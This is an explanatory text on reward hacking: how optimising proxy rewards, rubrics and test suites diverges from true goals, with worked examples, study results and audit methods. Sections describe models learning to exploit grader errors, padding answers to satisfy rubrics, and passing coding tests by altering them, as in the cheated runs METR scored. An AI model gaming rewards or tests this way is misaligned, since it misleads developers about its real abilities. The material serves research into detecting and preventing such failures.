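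Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, explain geometrically why the true reward can start to fall at a *critical point*. Consider an agent with one hour to divide between sweeping and mopping. An hour of sweeping is really worth 1 and an hour of mopping 2, but the proxy has these values the wrong way round. The agent starts idle and always changes its plan in the direction that raises the proxy fastest:

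| Stage | Sweeping | Mopping | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0 min | 0 min | 0 | 0 |
| Hour just filled | 40 min | 20 min | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 60 min | 0 min | 2 | 1 |

While the agent has spare time, it can do more of both jobs. Once the hour is full, it can raise the proxy only by replacing mopping with sweeping, which lowers the true reward. If the true values had been 2 for sweeping and 1.5 for mopping, the same replacement would have raised both rewards. Optimising a proxy is therefore less likely to lower the true reward when the two point in nearly the same direction.

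In general, the possible visit counts form a shape with flat faces, and the agent changes direction whenever it reaches a new face. Each change brings a risk that the true reward will start to fall. This risk tends to grow as optimisation continues, because the same change in behaviour increases the proxy by less and less. Karwowski and colleagues use this result to calculate when to stop early.

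They also trained agents in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and environments with random transitions. They made the proxies by mixing the true reward with another random reward in varying proportions. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. This percentage depends on how they generated the worlds and proxies, so it isn't an estimate of how often real systems will fail.

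### Speed and commute time

Laidlaw and colleagues count a policy trained on a correlated proxy as reward hacking if it ends up earning less true reward than the base policy, whether or not its true reward fell from a peak.

By this definition, the agent with the mop isn't hacking if the base policy is to stay idle, because its true reward falls from 1.33 to 1 but is still above the 0 it started at. If the base policy already did 40 minutes of sweeping and 20 of mopping, the same result would count as hacking. A designer who reports that a proxy passed this test should therefore say which base policy they used and how good it was.

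Their main example is Pan and colleagues' traffic task, with average speed as the proxy for total commute time. With ordinary human driving as the base policy, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. Suppose that 18 cars are on the highway, 2 are on the ramp, and each has 10 kilometres to go:

| | Ramp cars merge | Ramp cars stay put |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of highway cars | 50 km/h | 60 km/h |
| Speed of ramp cars | 40 km/h | 0 km/h |
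| Average speed | 49 km/h | 54 km/h |
| Average commute | 12.3 minutes | At least 15 minutes |

The last figure assumes the ramp cars have already waited an hour. Each further hour adds 6 minutes to the average commute but leaves the average speed at 54, so the proxy's error can grow without limit. The error doesn't show up in ordinary driving because people rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five environments. In all of them, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it led to a worse result. The table gives median true rewards, and higher is better:

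| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −57,380 | −930 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −599,000 | −43,400 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not tried |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The rows use different scales, so they can't be compared. In the insulin task, the true reward was the patient's health and the proxy prioritised saving money, roughly the reverse of Pan and colleagues' version. The tomato task is a small illustrative grid in which a robot can stand in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

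The last column shows that four of these tasks left plenty of room for improvement, so the agents' failures on them weren't due to the tasks being impossible. Researchers already knew these cases as examples of reward hacking, so they support the definition but don't show how many correlated proxies are hackable. The correlation also yields a guarantee for policies that stay close enough to the base policy, which can help a designer who must use an insufficient measure.

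### When rare errors remove the gain

A proxy's average error says little about how it will behave under pressure, because optimisation selects for the largest errors. Suppose the quality of a model's answers follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and compare two scorers:

- The noisy scorer adds a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1 to every answer. Its error is typically about 0.8.
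- The glitchy scorer is exactly right except for one answer in 10,000, to which it adds a random bonus of between 10 and 1,000 points. Its average error is only 0.05.

If the errors are unrelated to quality, best-of-n produces answers of this average quality:

| Answers sampled (n) | Noisy scorer | Glitchy scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 2.93 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 1.42 |
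| 100,000 | 3.10 | 0.01 |

The glitchy scorer is better when picking from up to a thousand answers. With 100,000 answers, about ten get a bonus, and the top-scoring answer is almost always the one with the biggest bonus. Its quality is no better than a random answer's, so nearly all the gain disappears. This is the heavy-tailed case that El-Mhamdi and Hoang warned about, and a test on a few thousand random answers would probably miss it.

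Both columns depend on errors being independent of quality, which may not be true of real scorers. If the glitch affects only nonsense, the chosen answers will be worse than random ones, but if it affects only excellent answers, it will do no harm.

Researchers can also test the assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of quality. At any given size of error, a better answer has a higher score, so if the assumption holds, shifting probability towards higher-scoring answers can't make the average quality worse than it was at the start, however heavy the tails are. In Laidlaw and colleagues' language-model experiment, the true score fell from 16.37 to 9.16. Unless training did something other than favour high-scoring answers, the proxy's errors there can't have been independent of quality.

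Gao and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion from their curves. If the error is independent and either normally distributed or small and bounded, the gold score should always rise with the proxy score. It didn't, so either the error had some other distribution or another mechanism was involved. They suspect extremal Goodhart, because optimisation produced answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

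### One measure, three optimisers

A measure can also be adequate for one kind of optimiser but not for another. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, illustrates this with a system that has only five possible answers, so every result can be calculated exactly:

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
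| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare answers, d and e, while proxy B overrates the most common answer, a. The starting policy's average true reward is 0.31.

Wahi compares simplified versions of three ways to optimise:

- *Weight training* multiplies each answer's probability by exp(λ × score), like the Boltzmann optimiser in the train example, with λ going up to 20.
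- *Selection* is best-of-n, with n going up to 4,096.
- *Prompting* multiplies the probabilities by exp(t × f), where f is −1, 0, 1, 1.5 and 2 for answers a to e. It uses whichever t between −2 and 2 gives the highest proxy score. A prompt can therefore favour one end of the list, but it can't single out an answer.

Applying these rules gives the following true rewards:

| Optimiser | Proxy A, best along the way | Proxy A, at full strength | Proxy B, at full strength |
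|---|---|---|---|
| Weight training | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Prompting | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.04 |

Proxy A works well for prompting, which nearly doubles the true reward and ends close to its best result, but it works badly for heavy selection. The best of 8 answers by proxy A earns a true reward of 0.68, but the best of 100 earns 0.29, which is below the starting policy. With 100 answers to choose from, the system often finds e, although the model gives that answer only once in 200 tries.

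Prompting fails badly with proxy B, so it isn't safer in general. The answer that proxy B overrates most is already common, so even a crude push toward it is enough to cause the failure. Best-of-4 also fails with this proxy, reducing the true reward to 0.05.

A correlation check would detect only one of these problems. Under the starting policy, proxy B has a correlation of −0.43 with the true reward, so it doesn't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of a proxy, while proxy A, with a correlation of 0.93, easily does.

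Distance can't be used to rank the optimisers by risk either. In another of Wahi's examples, three equally likely answers are all worthless, but the proxy gives the second one a score of 1. Changing their probabilities to 70, 15 and 15 per cent moves the policy 0.28 nats and reduces the average overestimate from 0.33 to 0.15. A much smaller move of 0.013 nats, to 33, 40 and 27 per cent, raises it from 0.33 to 0.40.

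Distance does limit how much worse the overestimate can get. If the proxy's error always lies within a range of width W, moving d nats changes the average error by at most W√(d/2). This limit is 0.31W for best-of-2, which may be useful, but 0.96W for best-of-16, which allows almost any change.

Wahi ran no language models for these comparisons, and the formulas for weight training and prompting stand in for much messier processes. The results prove that a measure's adequacy can depend on the optimiser, but Wahi doesn't estimate how often this happens in practice. In one case Wahi cites from a working system, a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate for explanations from 23.1 to 80.0 per cent by copying the judge's preferred vocabulary, while the system's precision at identifying defects didn't change.

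### What a passed test leaves open

The gold score is itself a proxy. Gao and colleagues' experiment measures the gap between a small reward model and a large one, but not between the large one and what people want. Their human labellers may have preferred answers that only appeared to meet their needs. In an earlier experiment that Gao and colleagues mention, a robotic hand learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If the gold score and the proxy share such a mistake, both curves rise together and the proxy appears to pass the test.

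Laidlaw and colleagues ran into this problem with their language model, which they found could hack even the "true" reward under enough optimisation pressure. They therefore didn't train it on that reward, although they did train on the true reward in their other environments. A designer can reduce the risk by having people check a sample of the most optimised answers, where a shared mistake is most likely to show up.

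A measure that passes at one optimisation strength may fail at a greater one. In Wahi's example, prompting with proxy A earns a true reward of 0.60 when t can go up to 2, but only 0.40 when t can go up to 4. The glitchy scorer looks excellent at a thousand answers but is useless at 100,000. In both cases, a smooth curve fitted to the weaker tests would have given little warning. Pan and colleagues' phase transitions show that the same can happen in more realistic tasks.

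Gao and colleagues' curves extrapolated well, but only for the same kind of model and optimiser. They didn't expect that their models could deliberately manipulate the reward model, and they warned that their formulas might not hold for models that could. A test with a weaker model can't reveal this kind of manipulation, known as adversarial Goodhart, if that model can't carry it out.

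## Judging a rubric or test suite used to train and grade language models

AI developers regularly have to decide whether a rubric or test suite is good enough for training or ranking language models. A rubric is a list of criteria a grader uses to score an answer. A test suite is a collection of short programs that run a piece of code and check what it does. Developers use test suites when the output is code, and rubrics in fields such as medicine, where no program can check the whole answer.

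### From criteria to a reward

Suppose a user writes: "My carbon monoxide alarm is sounding and I have a headache. What should I do?" Here is an invented rubric for the answer:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Tells the user to leave the building and call 999 | 3 |
| 2. Names three symptoms of carbon monoxide poisoning | 2 |
| 3. Names two household sources of the gas | 2 |
| 4. Recommends regular boiler servicing | 1 |
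| 5. Suggests staying inside to look for the source | −2 |

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe how training turns such a list into a reward:

1. The model in training writes several answers to the question.
2. Another language model, the grader, decides whether each criterion holds for each answer. Let gₖ be 1 if criterion k holds and 0 if it doesn't.
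3. The reward for an answer is the share of the total weight that it earns, R = [Σ wₖgₖ + Σ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ)] / Σ |wₖ|. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights and the second covers penalties.
4. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely.

The answer "Get everyone outside now and call 999" meets criterion 1 and avoids the penalty, so it earns (3 + 2)/10, or 0.5. A long leaflet about symptoms, sources and servicing that never tells the user to leave earns (2 + 2 + 1 + 2)/10, or 0.7. If the model writes both, training favours the leaflet.

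An empty answer scores 0.2 because it avoids the penalty. Other versions of the formula subtract penalties and divide by the positive weights alone. With those versions, an empty answer scores 0, but the leaflet still wins, by 0.63 to 0.38.

### Rejecting good work

A rubric or test suite can accept bad work, in which case meeting it isn't sufficient for a good result, or reject good work, in which case meeting it isn't necessary. The invented rubric makes both errors. It gives the leaflet the higher score. It also rejects "Get outside and call 911", which is correct advice for an American user, because criterion 1 requires the British emergency number. That answer gets only 0.2, no better than an empty page.

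Software tests often reject good work in the same way. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of these problems, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem independently, and another team checked every issue they flagged.

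An audit of 138 coding problems found serious flaws in the tests or the problem description in 59.4 per cent of them. In 35.5 per cent of the problems, the tests were too narrow. They required particular implementation details, so they failed many programs that worked. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests were too wide, meaning they checked for something the problem description never asked for.

OpenAI didn't choose these problems at random, so the flaw rate for the full set is probably lower. But the audit shows that a minimum of about 82 of the 500 problems, or 16 per cent, are flawed. Because it covered problems that o3 tended to fail, it was a good way to find tests that reject good work. It was less suited to finding tests that accept bad work, since those make a problem easier and o3 would probably have passed them.

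OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, many of the tests are too strict because programmers wrote them to verify one specific change, not as general requirements. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a separate audit of the whole set that found 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests required a program's components to have the exact names the original developers had given them.

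The best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. If OpenAI's estimate that 30 per cent of tasks are broken holds for the public ones, at most 70 percentage points of that score came from sound tasks, so the best model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Passing a broken task is poor evidence of programming skill, because the model may have guessed what the tests checked for or remembered the original code, or some of the tests may have been too lenient.

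Tests that reject good work harm training as well as rankings. If a model writes eight working programs and all eight fail because the tests require an arbitrary name, they get the same reward, so training does not favor any of them. If one program happens to use the required name, it gets a higher reward for a lucky guess.

### Passes that came from cheating

A model can also pass a test without doing the task, for example by altering the test. Whoever reports the results has to decide how much credit to give such a pass.

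METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

Counting cheated runs as successes rather than failures lengthens the horizon. The highest figure is more than 23 times the lowest, even though the model's behavior is the same. Neither rule is obviously right for measuring what the model could do, because a model that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. The choice is easier for a reward, because giving credit for cheating will train the model to cheat.

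### Criteria that graders pass too easily

Rubric graders accept bad work in less dramatic ways, and models learn to exploit their mistakes during training. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions, using either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). They checked the results with a panel of three stronger models from different companies, none of which was used in training. The panel used the same rubrics, so any disagreement came from the graders.

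Before training, they measured how often each grader credited a criterion that most of the panel rejected. During training, they looked at criteria that the grader had just started to credit, and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected:

| | Weak grader | Strong grader |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly credited before training, as a share of all medical verdicts | 10.3% | 4.8% |
| New medical credits that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% |
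| New science credits that the whole panel rejected | 63%, rising to 75% | 19–28% |

An error rate of about one verdict in ten can be too high for training. By the end of training with the weak grader, about two-thirds of the new medical credits were wrong by the panel's standard. Training had selected for the grader's errors, as optimisation usually does. With the strong grader, the share of wrong credits was lower and didn't rise.

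The weakly graded medical model's score also declined later in training on HealthBench, a separate set of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. The score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, although the weak grader's reward was still rising.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrong credits into three kinds. The last column shows how each might occur with the carbon monoxide rubric:

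| Grader's mistake | Share | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a criterion with several parts when only some are met | 36.0% | The answer says to call 999 but not to leave, and still passes criterion 1 |
| Treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The answer says the gas can kill, and the grader infers advice to leave |
| Matches the topic but not the exact claim | 29.4% | The answer mentions boilers, and the grader counts this as advice to service them |

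The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the types of mistake occurred in nearly the same proportions. A better grader therefore reduces the problem without changing which criteria are risky. A designer could split criterion 1 into "leave" and "call 999" so that a grader can't overlook half of it. But an answer that tells the user to call from inside the house would then earn partial credit.

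Using three judges throughout training is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a cheaper warning sign. They had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the model learns to meet the rubric's criteria without being shown them. In all four main runs, this measure closely followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and peaked within 100 training steps of it. The measure can help a designer decide when to stop training, but it can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the model's behaviour only with the rubric.

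### More complete and worse

Even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly could reward bad answers. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model trained with the strong grader with the same model before training. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the earlier version on 78.4 per cent when they judged without it.

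The judges also rated the answers without the rubric, on scales from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved, and the rubrics' weights help explain why. Criteria that reward an answer for containing something had 90.2 per cent of the weight, and criteria that check whether claims are true or forbid something had 8.6 per cent. During training, the share of the first kind that the model met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent.

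It's much easier to list facts a good answer should include than all the ways an answer could be misleading or bloated. A coverage list for these rubrics would show few criteria for accuracy and brevity. Mahmoud and colleagues say their evidence for this explanation is only correlational, since they didn't train a model on rubrics with more penalties. They also ran each configuration only once, so they can't say how much results vary between training runs.

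### How a sum lets one criterion make up for another

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found a similar reversal and attributes much of it to how designers add up the criteria. When the scores are summed, an answer that misses the one essential point can make up the lost reward by meeting several easy criteria, as the carbon monoxide leaflet does.

*Conjunctive* scoring puts criteria into groups and gives credit for a group only if all its criteria hold. In the carbon monoxide rubric, one group could contain the urgent advice and the penalty (criteria 1 and 5), and another the background information (criteria 2 to 4). Each group then has a weight of 5.

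Suppose a model already avoids the penalty, never names three symptoms, and meets criteria 3 and 4 independently, each 20 per cent of the time. Under a sum, learning to name the symptoms every time adds 0.2 to its average reward. Under conjunctive scoring it adds 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.02, because the model earns the reward only when it also meets the other criteria in the group. Conjunctive scoring therefore gives very little reward for isolated facts and much more for adding the last missing part of a group.

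A stricter option is a *gate*, a condition that reduces the whole score to zero if the answer fails it. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses one in a benchmark of 300 tasks for AI agents. It multiplies the rest of the score by a safety score, which is zero if the agent takes any action the task forbids, so good work elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

The three methods give the following scores if the grader makes no mistakes. The gate here is criterion 1:

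| Answer | Sum | Two groups | Sum with gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Get everyone outside now and call 999" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Leaflet with all the background but no advice to leave | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Leaflet with symptoms and sources only | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 900 words that meet every criterion, with the advice to leave at the end | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Get outside and call 911" | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Grouping stops the second leaflet from earning anything, but the complete leaflet still ties with the short, correct answer because the two groups' scores are added together. The gate corrects that. Neither method helps with the 900-word answer, since no criterion concerns the order of the advice. Both make the unfair rejection of the American answer worse. Strict scoring also magnifies random grading errors. If a grader wrongly rejects 3 per cent of the criteria that an answer meets, and its errors are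 independent, it will wrongly reject about 14 per cent of groups in which the answer meets all five criteria.

### What changing the sum achieved

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tests these ideas on a small model, Qwen3-4B, with two scores from HealthBench. The rubric score uses question-specific criteria of the same kind that the model trained on. The other score uses criteria that practising physicians agreed on and the researchers kept out of training. These criteria assess whether the answer makes the right decision for the user, for example whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

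| How the researchers rewarded the model | Rubric score | Held-out physician criteria |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum with half the response limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups that must hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 35.0 | 36.8 |
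| Rewritten groups with partial credit | 35.1 | 36.3 |

Training on the sum raised the rubric score by 5.5 points and cut the score on the physicians' criteria by more than half. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it produced over 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the referral not be buried in verbose text.

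Answers that were 42 per cent shorter scored hardly any better on the physicians' criteria, so length was not the main cause. The training data were not the cause either, because the model's score on those criteria rose to 66.3 when the researchers trained it to imitate example answers from the same collection.

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the loss. Rewriting the groups helped a little more when combined with *failure clauses*, sentences that make a group fail under some condition, such as delaying urgent care. But groups with partial credit did about as well, and so did a single overall score for the whole list, so the results don't show that criteria have to be all-or-nothing. None of the better methods scores each criterion separately and adds up the results.

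The best of these methods recovered less than 40 per cent of what the model had lost on the physicians' criteria, so changing how criteria are combined is only a partial repair. The omissions that Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise may account for much of the rest, since a group of criteria can't penalise buried advice if none of them covers it.

The researchers also show how to detect the danger before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, on a scale of 100:

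| Edit | Sum | Groups | Groups with failure clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a checklist item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

A paraphrase changed each reward by about 1 point, so changes of that size may be noise. Under the summed reward, an answer could lose its key advice, gain one empty mention and still score more than 6 points higher. Even with failure clauses, deleting the key advice lowered the reward by only 2.2 points. Any designer with a grader and a few hundred answers can run this check, though it reveals only the loopholes someone thinks to try.

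### Who graded the graders

Physicians wrote the held-out criteria in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, but a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, decided whether each answer met them. The researchers also asked two models to compare answers without seeing any rubric. This table gives the share of comparisons in which each preferred the untrained model to the one trained on the sum:

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
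|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical result holds with both judges, although they disagree about its size. In science, the judges disagree about whether training helped or did harm. In writing, both strongly preferred the trained model, so training on a summed rubric score doesn't always make answers worse.

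Model judges can be accurate on ordinary cases. Ye and colleagues had two people score 300 randomly chosen rubric items, and the benchmark's model judges gave exactly the same score on 95 per cent of them. But a model judge that read transcripts of the agents' work missed 12 of 27 safety violations that rule-checking programs had caught, and it missed the same 12 when the researchers also gave it the complete activity logs. If a designer can write a criterion as an exact rule, it is safer to check it with a program and use a model judge for the other criteria.

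### Four ways to audit a rubric

Ye and colleagues had two auditors, both senior PhD students in computer science, examine the rubrics for 180 tasks. They answered three yes-or-no questions about each:

- Does the rubric match the ability that the task should measure? (Yes for 94.4 per cent.)
- Does it cover the key conditions for success? (Yes for 96.1 per cent.)
- Can the grader see the evidence that the criteria require? (Yes for 97.2 per cent.)

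For the carbon monoxide rubric, an auditor should answer no to the first question, because the rubric should measure emergency advice but gives five of its eight positive points for background information. The answer to the second question is probably yes, since the rubric mentions leaving and calling for help. The answer to the third is yes, because the grader needs only the text of the response.

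The questions are quick to answer and can expose a rubric with the wrong purpose, but the answers depend on what the auditors know. The benchmark includes tasks on clinical pharmacy and earthquake-resistant design, where a computer scientist might not notice a missing requirement. The auditors also weren't trying to exploit the rubric, so a yes doesn't rule out a model learning to exploit it during training.

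*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare a rubric with the task. The model splits the user's request into separate requirements, marks each as covered, partially covered or uncovered by the rubric, and writes new criteria for the gaps. The carbon monoxide question contains two requirements. The rubric covers what to do about the alarm but only partially covers what to do about the headache, because it requires a list of symptoms but not advice to get medical help.

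To test their method, Tkachenko and colleagues ranked answers from eight models by the generated rubrics and by expert-written ones. Marking the requirements added fewer than one criterion per rubric on average and left the correlation between the two rankings at 0.362, where 1 would mean they always gave the same order. This step misses anything the user didn't mention, such as the need to put urgent advice first.

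They next asked a model for deliberately weak answers that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer who saw only the question and the weak answer listed its defects, and any that the rubric had missed became new criteria. This raised the correlation to 0.388. For the carbon monoxide rubric, the leaflet is an obvious weak answer to try. After two full rounds of additions and deletions, the correlation reached 0.428, higher than rival methods achieved but still far from agreement with experts. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the results.

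In *RubricCraft*, Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues (2026) compare several attempts at the same task to find differences that no criterion scores. In their example, a user asks for a column of totals in a spreadsheet. One attempt uses formulas and another pastes in the same numbers. Both pass every criterion, but only the formulas will update when the data change. Comparing attempts can also reveal unfair criteria, which reject attempts a reviewer would call correct.

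For the carbon monoxide question, the comparison would find both faults that the other audits missed. An attempt that begins with the advice to leave and one that ends with it both score 1 if they meet every criterion. An attempt that says to call 911 fails criterion 1, although the advice is right for an American. But if every attempt omits the warning not to go back inside, comparing them won't reveal the omission.

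Hasanbeig and colleagues tested their rubrics on spreadsheets that three AI models had produced. Their rubrics passed 29.5 per cent of 312 wrong spreadsheets, while rubrics that a model wrote from the task and the original spreadsheet passed 42.6 per cent. The improvement came from the first draft, for which they gave the rubric writer more detailed instructions and the differences between the correct spreadsheet and the original. The comparison of attempts doesn't explain the improvement, because their rubrics did about as well before any repairs.

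The evidence for comparing attempts across models comes from a smaller check, in which Hasanbeig and colleagues compared attempts from three models and repaired 20 rubrics that a check on a single attempt had accepted. AI reviewers examined 19 of these repairs and judged 11 to be improvements, 4 neutral and 4 harmful. One kind of harmful repair made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models shared. The reviewers also found that the reference spreadsheet was wrong in 11 of the 19 tasks. If several models disagree with a rubric in the same way, the designer should therefore also check the rubric's reference answer.

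| Audit | What it finds in the carbon monoxide rubric | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Three questions to people | Too much weight on background | Gaps outside the auditors' knowledge |
| Marking requirements | No medical advice for the headache | Needs that the user didn't state |
| Deliberately weak answers | The leaflet scores 0.7 | Weaknesses that the reviewer also overlooks |
| Comparing attempts | Buried advice, and the demand for 999 | Mistakes that all attempts share |

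The designer can rewrite criterion 1 as "Opens by telling the user to get everyone outside and call the local emergency number", give zero to any answer that fails it, and add a criterion about medical help. The leaflets and the 900-word answer then score zero, and the short British and American answers get equal marks. Before training on the new rubric, the designer should use it to pick the best answers from several hundred and ask someone who handles such emergencies to read them. This is a small version of the gold-score experiment.

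## Using a measure that is known to be insufficient

Most measures fail at least one of these tests, but designers still have to use something. They have five main options, and each guarantee depends on an assumption:

| Option | What it guarantees | What the designer must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Stay near the base policy | A minimum gain in true reward | They know how well the proxy correlates with the true reward |
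| Stop early | True reward never falls during training | They know how far apart the two rewards can be |
| Keep changing the proxy | Optimisation reaches the best result | They can measure every feature |
| Use several proxies | No badly overrated option wins | The proxies don't share a mistake |
| Hold some measures back | Failures stay visible | Nothing else in training teaches the system to pass them |

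### Staying near the base policy

A proxy that correlates with true reward under a base policy may not do so under policies that behave very differently. But if a new policy visits roughly the same situations as the base policy, the correlation limits how far the proxy can diverge from true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues use this to derive a lower bound on the gain in true reward.

T is the true reward and P is the proxy, each measured in standard deviations above or below its average under the base policy. Their correlation is r.

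1. Split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder: P = rT + E. Under the base policy, E averages 0, is uncorrelated with T and has variance 1 − r².
2. Let G be the average of T under the new policy, and g the average of P. Both averages were 0 under the base policy, so G and g are the gains. Averaging the equation in step 1 gives G = (g − average of E) / r.
3. Let b be the share of the base policy's time that goes to a particular action in a particular state, and q the new policy's share. The average of E under the new policy is Σ(q − b)E. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most √(Σ bE²) × √(Σ (q − b)²/b).
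4. The first root equals √(1 − r²). The sum in the second root is the *chi-squared distance* between the two policies, D.

Together, these steps give

G ≥ [g − √((1 − r²)D)] / r.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the new policy raises the proxy by one standard deviation. At a distance of 1, the true reward must rise by at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.5 standard deviations. This lower bound falls to zero at a distance of about 2.78, beyond which it no longer guarantees any gain. At a distance of 4, it is (1 − 1.2)/0.8, or −0.25.

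The distance grows very quickly when a policy does something the base policy rarely does. If human drivers spend 1 per cent of their time stopped on a ramp and the new policy spends 10 per cent, the distance is 0.82. If human drivers spend only 0.01 per cent of their time there, the distance is about 100. If they never stop there, the bound doesn't apply.

A weaker correlation lowers the largest gain the bound can guarantee, even though the formula divides by r. The proxy gain can't exceed √D, so the bound can guarantee at most (1 − √(1 − r²))/r times √D, which is 0.5√D at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.15√D at 0.3.

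The designer also has to know the correlation over everything the base policy does, which a sample may not show. For example, the glitchy scorer was exactly right except for a random bonus on one answer in 10,000. If every bonus from 10 to 1,000 points is equally likely, its correlation with quality is only about 0.17. But a sample of 1,000 answers has a 90 per cent chance of containing no glitch, which would make the correlation look perfect.

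Even with the right correlation, the bound may be too conservative to be useful. For any correlation between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a case in which some policy improves both the proxy and true rewards, but the bound never rises above zero. A designer who relied on the bound in such a case would keep the base policy, avoiding reward hacking but missing the improvement.

### Penalties for moving away

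To apply the bound during training, the designer subtracts a penalty from the proxy reward. This is a form of *regularisation*, which discourages a system from moving too far from a reference. The penalty is λ√D, where λ is √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, so a less reliable proxy gets a stronger penalty.

Language model developers already penalize the KL divergence between the two policies' choices of action. This penalty differs from the chi-squared penalty in two ways.

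One problem with a penalty on action probabilities is that it compares actions instead of the situations they lead to. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step has almost the same action probabilities as the base policy, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost none of the penalties based only on action probabilities can guarantee a lower bound. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two comparisons are the same, because the answer is the only action and no later situation follows.

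KL divergence also penalises rare behaviour less than chi-squared distance does. When the human drivers' time on the ramp drops from 1 per cent to 0.01 per cent, the chi-squared distance grows about 120 times, but the KL divergence rises only from 0.14 to 0.60 nats.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in their five environments. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, and higher is better:

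| Environment | Base policy | KL penalty on actions | KL penalty on visits | Chi-squared penalty on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2,280 | −1,330 | −1,250 | −1,150 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin | −72,600 | −73,400 | −48,900 | −47,600 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

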